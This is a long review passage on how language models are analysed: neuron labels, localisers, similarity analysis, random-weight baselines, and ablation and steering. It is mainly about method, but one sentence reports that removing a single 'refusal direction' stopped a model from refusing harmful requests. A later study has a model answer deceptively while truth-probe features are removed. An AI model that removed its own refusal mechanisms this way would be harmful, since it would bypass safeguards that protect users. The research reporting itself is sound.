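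Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that affect the model's answers. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the values of some neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as the same number of neurons chosen at random, though they did somewhat better on numbers. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts did much better on every task. In the first layer, the best 20% of these produced about 80% of the whole layer's effect. So some neurons did carry the information, but the labels mostly selected other neurons. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

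These error rates come from an early labelling method and a small model, and more recent labels may be more accurate. But any score based on top examples and a few random ones will miss the same kind of error, however good the model that writes the labels. The top examples of a sparse-autoencoder feature can also mislead, and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible-looking features even from networks with random weights.

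### Localising a language network

A functional localiser avoids some of these problems because researchers choose in advance which conditions to compare. Neuroscientists use one to find the human language network, which they define by its responses rather than its anatomy. Volunteers in a scanner read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the network consists of the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences. Damage confined to these areas impairs language but leaves arithmetic, reasoning and the understanding of other people's thoughts largely intact.

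AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same localiser to language models. They presented 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded every entry of the activation after every layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each, which gives 131,072 units. For each unit, they compared the size of its activation in the two conditions with a Welch's t-test:

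t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's mean responses to sentences and to non-words, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. A large t means the unit reliably responds more to sentences than to non-words. They defined the model's language network as the 1% of units with the largest t, which is about 1,310 units in Llama 3 8B.

They then set these units to zero in ten models. Without them, Mistral 7B continued the prompt "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When the same number of randomly chosen units were zeroed instead, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Zeroing only the top 0.125% lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. Like the human network, the selected units responded most to sentences when tested on new stimuli, and less to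 scrambled words or to nonsense with normal grammar. They also responded more to English than to arithmetic or computer code.

This is good evidence that the selected units matter to the models. Whether they form a *language* network is less clear. In people, the case for a separate network depends on patients who lose language and can still reason. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that they cannot show this in a language model, because a model that can no longer understand its prompt fails at every task. Their ablation would look the same if the localiser had found units that all text processing needs. The random-unit control shows that losing just any 1% of units is not so harmful. It doesn't rule out that the selected units have unusually large activations and that zeroing other large units would do as much damage. (Zeroing a unit can also put a model into a state that it would never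 normally enter.)

A localiser also returns a top 1% of units for any contrast, including a meaningless one, so researchers need to check that the selection is stable. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, tested this for 67 points of English grammar in seven models. They contrasted grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions and ran the localiser separately on two halves of the data. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the point of grammar. When they randomly labelled grammatical sentences "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the selections shared about 1%.

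A unit can respond very reliably to a grammatical error and still contribute little to the model's preference for the correct sentence. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently a point of grammar selected the same units and how much accuracy fell when those units were ablated. Ablating the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units, but the loss ranged from 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B.

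### Localisers for reasoning

The results are weaker outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more localisers from neuroscience. One contrasts hard and easy arithmetic. The other, which neuroscientists use to find brain areas involved in thinking about other minds, contrasts stories about a character with an outdated belief with stories about a photograph that shows an outdated scene. The selected units were specifically important for mathematics in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about beliefs in only four.

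*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with 16 models of up to 90 billion parameters and added a second control, the units that responded least during the task. Ablating the selected units did no more harm than ablating either control group. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating units from the arithmetic localiser also harmed reasoning about beliefs more than ablating units from the belief localiser did. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the stimuli may be too narrow. The belief localiser uses only ten stories of each kind. That is enough for a brain scan, but with hundreds of thousands of units to choose from, some could easily be selected by chance.

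Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did find some specialised units for reasoning, by choosing units differently. They gave six large models pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For each MLP neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation by the gradient of the answer with respect to that neuron. The product estimates how much that change shifts the model from one answer to the other. They did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

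The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks came from the same domain and by 3.0% otherwise. Setting one task's top neurons to their values from the alternative prompts lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Shared vocabulary could explain some of this, since social tasks all mention people. But GPT-2, which was no better than chance at the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

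Han and colleagues used larger models than most of the localiser studies and a different kind of unit, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, their method probably succeeded partly because it picks units that affect the answer, while a localiser picks units that respond differently to two kinds of text. Their evidence for "modules" is stronger in some domains than in others. For social reasoning, the losses were only 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it.

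Other recent work shows that results can depend heavily on how neurons are selected. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or to English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt the models' Chinese significantly more than their English in every case, while the corresponding result for English was unreliable. The asymmetry reversed under another standard measure of a neuron's importance. A researcher who used only one measure might have concluded that these models have specialized neurons for only one of the two languages.

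Even a close match with patients may reveal little about which units matter. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) disturbed units in a model and compared its picture-naming errors with those of people with aphasia. Disturbing random units matched the patients' overall pattern of errors just as well as disturbing units picked out by a localiser. At least at this level of detail, the amount and kind of damage mattered more than which units were damaged.

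### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) makes no claim about any single unit. Researchers present the same n stimuli to two systems and measure, within each system, how far apart the responses to every pair of stimuli are. This gives each system an n × n table of distances called a dissimilarity matrix. They then correlate the two matrices across all pairs:

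r = corr(D_A(i, j), D_B(i, j)), for all i < j

D_A(i, j) is the distance between system A's responses to stimuli i and j, such as the Euclidean distance or 1 minus the cosine similarity.

The method depends heavily on the stimuli. Suppose a researcher uses two long sentences about animals (a dog and a horse) and two short sentences about tools (a hammer and a saw). Model A has one unit, which is 1 for animals and −1 for tools. Model B also has one unit, which is 1 for long sentences and −1 for short ones. Both models produce this matrix:

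| | Dog | Horse | Hammer | Saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Hammer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Saw | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is exactly 1, although model A knows nothing about length and model B knows nothing about animals. Adding a thousand more long animal sentences and short tool sentences would not change it. The researcher needs sentences that separate the two properties, such as one of each combination:

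| Pair of sentences | Distance in model A | Distance in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Long animal, short animal | 0 | 2 |
| Long animal, long tool | 2 | 0 |
| Long animal, short tool | 2 | 2 |
| Short animal, long tool | 2 | 2 |
| Short animal, short tool | 2 | 0 |
| Long tool, short tool | 0 | 2 |

The correlation is now −0.5, and with many sentences of each kind it would be close to zero. The confound is easy to see in this example, but natural sentences differ in length, word frequency, topic, grammar and emotional tone at once. No set of stimuli can separate every property from every other.

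### Simple features take up more room

Another difficulty, even with well-chosen stimuli, is that a distance reflects whatever varies most in the activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to compute an easy feature and a hard one that mattered equally to the task. The easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the activations. This may be partly because networks learn easy features first. When they trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

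*Representation biases* (2025) gives another reason. A network can compute a complicated, nonlinear feature in many different ways, which tends to spread the feature thinly across many dimensions. Two networks trained on the same task may therefore represent such a feature with quite different activity, even if both compute it perfectly. Representations are similarly biased towards features that are common in the training data.

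An invented example shows how this bias can distort RSA. Suppose two models each have two units. In both models, the first unit is 3 or −3 depending on an easy feature that they share. The second unit is 1 or −1 depending on a hard feature, and the two models' hard features are unrelated. If the researcher uses squared distances and many stimuli that vary all three features independently, a difference in the easy feature adds 36 to a distance and a difference in the hard feature adds 4. The correlation between the two distance matrices is then about 0.99. If the models' answers depend mainly on the hard features, the models could behave very differently despite this high correlation. The bias can also hide a similarity, since two models might share a hard feature but differ in an easy one that dominates their distances.

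### What similarity can show

RSA can still test a specific prediction about structure and show which of several descriptions fits a system best. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, used it to test how much a model's word choices reveal about its activations. They gave eight models 5,000 nouns. In one task, the model picked the two words most closely related to each noun from a list of 16 words. In another, it named five words associated with the noun. The researchers treated two nouns as similar if they led to similar responses, and compared these similarities with those in the model's activations.

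The correlation was 0.43 for the first task and 0.18 for free association. Two older sources of word similarity, FastText and BERT, had correlations of 0.20 and 0.11. Adding the choices to the other sources slightly improved predictions of activation similarity for held-out words. This is useful when the public can query a model but can't inspect its activations.

The best match, at 0.74, came from the average of the *other* models' activations. Much of what RSA detects in a language model is therefore common to language models in general and does little to explain why a particular model behaves as it does. The layer where activations best matched the model's choices also depended on how the researchers obtained a word's activation. The match peaked about 30% of the way through the layers with a prompt focused on the word, and at around 72% when they averaged over 50 ordinary sentences. Schiekiera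 and colleagues describe their results as correlational and suggest changing the activations to see whether the model's choices change in the predicted way.

### Do language models resemble brains?

Researchers use similar reasoning to compare models with brains, though often with a different calculation. They give a model the same sentences that volunteers read or hear in a scanner, and fit a linear regression that predicts each voxel's response from the model's activations. They then correlate the predicted and real responses on material not used to fit the regression. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) notes that such predictions work for new sentences and contexts. It takes this to show at least some correspondence between the model and the human language network, but doesn't claim that they match part for part.

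The case rests on more than a single correlation. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that small sets of units from their language localiser predicted activity in the brain's language network better than random units did. Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025), in *Explanations of Deep Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, used brain recordings from 147 people listening to stories. They predicted brain activity from scores for how much each earlier word influenced a model's prediction of the next word, instead of from the model's activations. These scores, only ten numbers per word, predicted activity across the language network, and did better than the activations in early language areas. Earlier layers best predicted activity in areas involved in early processing, and later layers in areas involved in more complex language.

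Rahimi and colleagues suggest that models and brains share ways of combining words with their context. That is possible, but some of their best predictions were for Heschl's gyrus, which processes sound, and the models received only text. Properties that affect both the scores and the sound of a story, such as word length or sentence rhythm, might explain part of the match. Rahimi and colleagues also say that earlier findings of similarity may have come from having so many features available for prediction.

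A dispute over Centaur has sharpened the disagreement. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. In 2025 they reported that this training had brought the model's activations closer to human brain activity. Part of their evidence came from a game in which players choose a spaceship, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose an alien who may give them treasure. Centaur's activations predicted players' brain activity better than the original Llama's did, with a correlation of up to about 0.37.

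Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, used brain recordings from the same game to argue that such matches are easy to obtain. They asked general-purpose models to play and, after each decision, write down an activity level for each of 14 brain regions. The average correlation with the human pattern was 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.86 for GPT-5.1. These models had not been trained on brain data for the task.

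The numbers are striking but do little to undermine Centaur's result. Da Pelo and colleagues put an example of a brain pattern in the instructions. If some regions are always more active than others during the game, a model could get a high correlation by repeating that example. Binz and colleagues instead tested each region separately, checking whether Centaur's activations predicted changes in that region's activity during the game, which a repeated pattern could not do. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is not a replication, that the correlations are not comparable, and that the models may have reproduced the example.

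Their comparison of behaviour has a similar weakness. General-purpose models predicted human choices nearly as well as Centaur, with an average error of 0.54 for the best of them against Centaur's 0.51. But the researchers had given the general-purpose models information about the current round's rewards. Without it, the best model's error rose to 0.669, close to the 0.693 expected from guessing.

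Their argument about what a match can show is more convincing than their experiments. A player's brain activity and a model's activations both change when a treasure appears, so each can help predict the other even if the brain and the model use that information in completely different ways. Better prediction after training may mean only that the model tracks more of the events that matter in the game. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, take a moderate position on language. They accept successful prediction as evidence that models capture dimensions relevant to human language processing, but ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone claims a shared mechanism.

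Some researchers have begun to collect causal evidence. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026), they removed selected parameters from models and measured how much worse the models then predicted brain activity. Predictions worsened mainly in brain areas that specialise in language. The researchers also removed random parameters to separate the effect of the selected ones from that of damage in general. The results link the models' match with brain activity to identifiable parts of the models, but they don't show that the brain computes the same features in the same way, because the researchers intervened only on the models.

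## Can the methods find structure in an untrained network?

Before training, a language model has its final architecture, but its weights are random numbers and its output is gibberish. If a method finds a "sentiment direction" in such a network, finding one in the trained model doesn't by itself show that the model learned about sentiment. Researchers therefore sometimes repeat an analysis on the same architecture with random weights, as a random-weights baseline. The best-known precedent in neuroscience is an fMRI scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity.

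### The salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported scanning the brain of a single dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling. In just under six minutes, the scanner took 140 images, some while a photograph was showing and some during rest.

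The researchers then ran a standard analysis, testing whether the signal in each of 8,064 voxels was stronger during the photographs than during rest. They counted a voxel as active if p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 1,000 tests, and they ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. Sixteen voxels passed, and some of them formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

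In pure noise, 8,064 tests at a threshold of 0.001 should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen is not surprising either, because the analysis blurred neighbouring voxels together, which tended to make false positives occur in clumps.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A researcher who would accept p < 0.05 for one test would require p < 0.000006 for each of 8,064 tests. This keeps the probability of any false positive below 5%. It is often too strict for brain scans, because neighbouring voxels are not independent, so Bennett and colleagues used a method that accounts for the image's smoothness. They also tried a more lenient correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. Neither method found any active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%.

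Every major software package already included these corrections, but many neuroscientists did not use them. Bennett and colleagues found that 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used a correction, but only 9 of 42 studies at one conference poster session did. Their salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correcting brain-scan results.

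### Chance findings in 768 dimensions

The same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of the 768 entries in a BERT activation correlates with the sentiment of a film review, and that in fact none of them does. At the 5% level, the expected number of false positives is:

768 × 0.05 = 38.4

If the tests are independent, the researcher will usually find between 26 and 50 "sentiment neurons", and the chance of finding none is practically zero. Testing all 12 layers would produce about 460. With 300 reviews, a correlation of only 0.113 is enough to pass, although it accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in sentiment.

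A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.000065. Retesting on a fresh set of reviews would also help, since only about two of the 38 entries would pass again.

### Sentiment in a random BERT

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) used a BERT with entirely random weights as a counterpart to the salmon. They gave it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and, at each layer, averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence to get one vector per sentence. They then found the principal components of these vectors, the directions along which the sentences differ most, and correlated each component with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the same vectors also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

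These two results look alike but have different causes. Each correlation is weak, and the researchers deliberately left the correlations uncorrected, as in the salmon study, and do not expect them to survive a correction. The probe, however, made one prediction per sentence and succeeded on sentences it had not seen. It succeeded because the reviews contain words such as "dull" and "wonderful", which the network had received as input.

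The comparison with the salmon is therefore only partly apt, because the random BERT's activations contain information about the reviews, while the salmon's voxels contained nothing about the photographs. It would be correct to say that information about sentiment is present in this network, but wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not prevent that error.

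### Why random weights do not erase the input

In a fully random BERT, even the starting vectors are random, so the vectors for "dull" and "boring" are unrelated. But "dull" has the same starting vector every time it appears, so the average vector over a sentence still depends on which words the sentence contains. In 768 dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a probe can pick out the contribution of "dull" and learn from the labelled examples that the word tends to appear in bad reviews.

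The layers then scramble these vectors, but scrambling need not make a property unreadable. Consider an activation with two entries. The first, x₁, is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and x₂ is 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one. A layer replaces them with:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂

Neither new entry reliably indicates the sentiment on its own. For example, a long negative review and a short positive one both have h₁ = 0. But h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, so a linear probe that gives both entries equal weight is right every time. More generally, if a layer multiplies an activation x of any size by an invertible matrix R, any linear probe that worked on x has an equivalent that works exactly as well on Rx. A square matrix of random numbers is invertible with probability 1.

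Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, which could in principle give two different inputs the same activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that different inputs lead to different activations, both at initialisation and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two inputs with the same activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives a similar theorem for each layer of a randomly initialised transformer.

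These theorems guarantee that the information survives, but not that a linear probe can read it. In practice, random layers make many properties somewhat harder to read without hiding them. The residual stream helps because it carries the starting vector through every layer.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers train a probe to find a chosen concept, such as sentiment, but nobody tells a sparse autoencoder what to look for. If it returns a feature with a clear meaning, the feature appears to come from the model itself, so sparse autoencoders might be less vulnerable to this problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested whether they are in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

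They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each trained model and of several random versions. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained starting vectors. A third was the model before its first training step. They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random starting vector each time it appeared, so a word such as "dull" no longer had a consistent vector.

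To score the features, the researchers had Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder. In a test known as fuzzing, the same model then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 would mean the label was useless.

| Measure | What it captures | Random compared with trained |
|---|---|---|
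| Fuzzing score | Whether the label picks out the tokens that activate the feature | Overlapping in the largest model; lower for random weights in small ones |
| Reconstruction | How closely the features add up to the original activation | Similar in many settings |
| Token entropy | How many different tokens activate the feature | Rises through the layers of trained models; lower, and does not rise, in random ones |

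The control scored close to chance on fuzzing, so the scoring procedure can give a failing score. The random networks passed because they preserved the identity of each token. This also explains why entropy separated them from the trained models. A feature that activates only on the token "span" has an entropy of zero, while one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they tracked something more abstract than a word.

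In the web forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers mostly blamed the scoring for the result. A single-token feature is the easiest kind to label, because "activates on this token" is a simple and accurate description. An autoencoder that finds only these features can therefore get a high average score. The researchers also pointed out that Anthropic's researchers had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Anthropic's team found many single-token features, such as those for "span", "file" and "nature", but could make little sense of the other features.

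This is a reasonable defence of sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues largely agree with it. They accept that autoencoders may find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that the average scores fail to show it. But the defence implies that the usual scores are poor evidence of what a model has learned. The problem may be worse for text than for other data. Earlier researchers found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not correspond to rare and distinct inputs the way a word like "serendipitous" does.

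Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why random layers produce features. The first is that text already has the structure that autoencoders are designed to find. If a starting vector is a sum of a few features from a large set, multiplying it by a matrix gives a sum of the same few features pointing in new directions. The second is that random layers add some of this structure themselves. When they passed word vectors through a small random network, an autoencoder could describe the output with fewer features than it needed for the input. They leave open which effect matters more.

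In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They took activations from trained models and held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to edit the model's knowledge, the restricted and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

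One of the restricted versions was less random than this suggests, because its feature directions could move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting point, far more than two random directions would have, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The experiment is better evidence that high scores are too easy to get than that the learned features are arbitrary.

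Their test on artificial data avoids this difficulty because they built the activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They trained four types of autoencoder on these activations, and all four explained about 71% of the variation. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

Some methods do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in the dimensions of three models, without training a probe or an autoencoder. The average detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.801 for the trained Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.608 for a random version, 0.763 and 0.603 for Gemma 3 4B, and 0.844 and 0.679 for Mistral 7B. In the random versions, none of the 175 features reached 0.75 for Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did for Mistral. The paper used only one random version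 of each model, but the gaps are large. It attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities among the starting vectors that survive the random layers.

### A test against random weights

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test, which works with any method that produces a score:

1. Run the method on the trained model and record its score, such as the accuracy of a probe on held-out sentences.
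2. Create B copies of the network with new random weights.
3. Repeat the whole analysis on each copy, which includes training a new probe.
4. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained model, and call this number k.
5. Calculate p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 untrained copies match the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is 1/101, when none match. In that case, even twenty copies would be enough to get p below 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

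The researchers applied it to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

| Property | Model and data | Against guessing | Against random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT, 1,000 film-review sentences | Every layer better, by a large margin | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT, 500 sentences | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better, by a much smaller margin |
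| Location of named places | Pythia 160M | Starting vectors already far better | Final layers significantly better |

The sentiment result is the most striking. If the researchers used the usual 5% level, then at every layer at least five of the 100 random networks must have done as well as the trained BERT. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage grew in the later layers, and a larger sample of reviews might have made it statistically significant.

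For the location probe, the researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained starting vectors. A linear probe on those vectors explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude (R² ≈ 0.45). After the vectors had passed through all the random layers, a probe still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. A small gain can produce a ratio that large if the random networks differ little from one another. For example, if the standard deviation of their R² were 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would be enough.

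The choice of baseline also determines what the comparison shows. The location experiment kept the trained starting vectors, so it measured only what the layers added. A baseline with every weight random would also have counted the information in the starting vectors as learned. Méloux and colleagues suggest several other baselines, such as partly trained models, shuffled labels and random rotations of the activations. A rotation leaves all the information equally available to a linear probe, so it would be useless for testing one. But it would disrupt anything special about individual entries, which makes it a good control for claims about single neurons.

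### Information that training did not add

Méloux and colleagues call this kind of correction "a low bar". A random network can't write a sentence, so scoring higher than one shows only that training made a property easier to read, not that the model uses it. The tense probe in the earlier "goal" or "profit" example could beat any number of random networks, even though the output doesn't depend on tense. The test also can't show which of several incompatible explanations is right if they all beat the baseline. Some methods for matching a network to an algorithm succeed even on random networks.

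Failing the test is just as easy to misread, because a finding that also holds for a random network can still be true of the trained one. Méloux and colleagues make this point about their own part-of-speech result. The layers that failed the test do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the starting vectors and would have survived random layers too. The failure is evidence against the claim that those layers computed the information, but not against the claim that they contain it.

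The trained model may even depend on information that can also be read from a random network. For instance, to repeat a name from earlier in a text, a model needs to keep track of which token appeared where. A probe for token identity might well fail the test, because token identity is easy to read from a random network. But a trained model that lost this information could no longer copy the name.

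## Do ablation and steering show what the model uses?

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing an activation while the model runs and comparing the model's output with and without the change. They can remove part of the activation, replace it, or add to it.

### Removing, replacing and adding

To ablate a direction, researchers take a vector v of length 1 that points along it. The product h·v measures how far the activation h extends in that direction, and subtracting that much of v leaves nothing there:

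h′ = h − (h·v)v

If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to v. A probe with weights along v would now give the same answer for every text. The model continues computing from h′ instead of h.

In the invented model that chooses between "goal" and "profit" with the score 3h₁, removing the tense direction (0, 1) changes none of the scores, while removing the topic direction (1, 0) sets them all to 0.

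Activation patching needs two prompts with different answers, such as "The Colosseum is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". Researchers run both, copy one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, and measure how far the output moves towards "Paris":

effect = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

Each term is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If this difference is −3 in the Colosseum run, 3 in the Eiffel Tower run and 1.5 after patching, the effect is 4.5/6, so patching this one activation closes three quarters of the gap between the two runs.

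In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, often at every token position, so that h′ = h + αv. They usually get v by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another.

| Intervention | If the output changes | If the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate a direction | The output depended on something in that direction | The model doesn't need it, or something else can do its job |
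| Patch an activation | The activation carries enough to move the output while the rest of the run stays as it was | The difference between the prompts reaches the output by another route |
| Steer | Later layers can respond to the direction | Later layers ignore it, or the push was too weak |

Steering supports the weakest conclusion of the three, because a model may respond to a large push in a direction that hardly varies in ordinary text. The evidence is stronger when several interventions agree. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites an example from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found a single direction behind most of a model's refusals of harmful requests. When they removed it from every layer, the model stopped refusing.

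### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) made an early systematic comparison of the information probes can read from a model and the information the model uses. They tried to remove information about a property, such as each word's part of speech, from BERT's representations, and tested whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

Removing a single direction is often not enough, because a new probe may still recover the property from another. The researchers therefore trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none could recover the property. BERT then made its predictions from the altered activations. This process can remove hundreds of directions, which might harm the predictions whatever those directions contain, so the researchers also removed equal numbers of random directions for comparison.

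Removing information about parts of speech from BERT badly damaged its predictions, but removing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could read those boundaries well. Across the properties tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

The method has two weaknesses. The projections remove only what a linear probe can find, so BERT might still use a nonlinear trace of the property. They also remove any information that tends to occur with the property, so a drop in performance might come from losing something else. Later researchers have asked that such interventions be both complete and selective, but removing more directions makes an intervention more complete and less selective.

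Other interventions did show that BERT used grammatical information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes one in which researchers altered BERT's encoding of whether a word belongs to a relative clause. BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs then shifted as the rules of English predict.

### Reading and influence in recent models

A probe's direction can influence a model's output even when the features most closely aligned with it do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it favoured "True" or "False". A truth probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction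 matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

They then removed various sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer flipped:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score, counting how active each was | 17.6% | 39.9% |
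| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading more than three times as much as removing the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the aligned features also took away more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the amount removed doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped.

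The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than its results support. When the researchers removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of answers flipped, so the probe had found something that the model used. The results are evidence against judging a feature's importance by its angle to a probe. The first row of the table also shows that probes can help to find influential features if researchers account for how active those features are. Removing the features mainly changed answers from "True" to "False", which is not quite the effect a "truth" label would suggest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were in that direction, and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The study covers one layer of one model.

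The direction that best detects a property is often poor at changing a model's behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The directions that best detected truthfulness had an AUROC of about 0.96 but steered weakly. In Gemma, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements was nearly useless as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.596, but adding it still changed the model's behaviour.

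Kriegeskorte and Douglas's two-voxel example suggests why. A good probe may give large weights to entries that only help it cancel out something irrelevant. Adding the probe's weights to an activation then puts much of the change in those entries, where it may have no effect on the model's output.

A weak probe is an even less reliable guide to what the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction that distinguishes cases where a model gives up its answer. In three models, the directions scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778 as probes, and even the weakest was significantly better than chance. Ablating the first two had no effect, while ablating the third reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a score above which ablation has an effect, and other results show that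 a higher score doesn't guarantee one. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing its direction restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where the model Minerva 7B had suppressed it, while removing the direction for the false answer restored it in 11.

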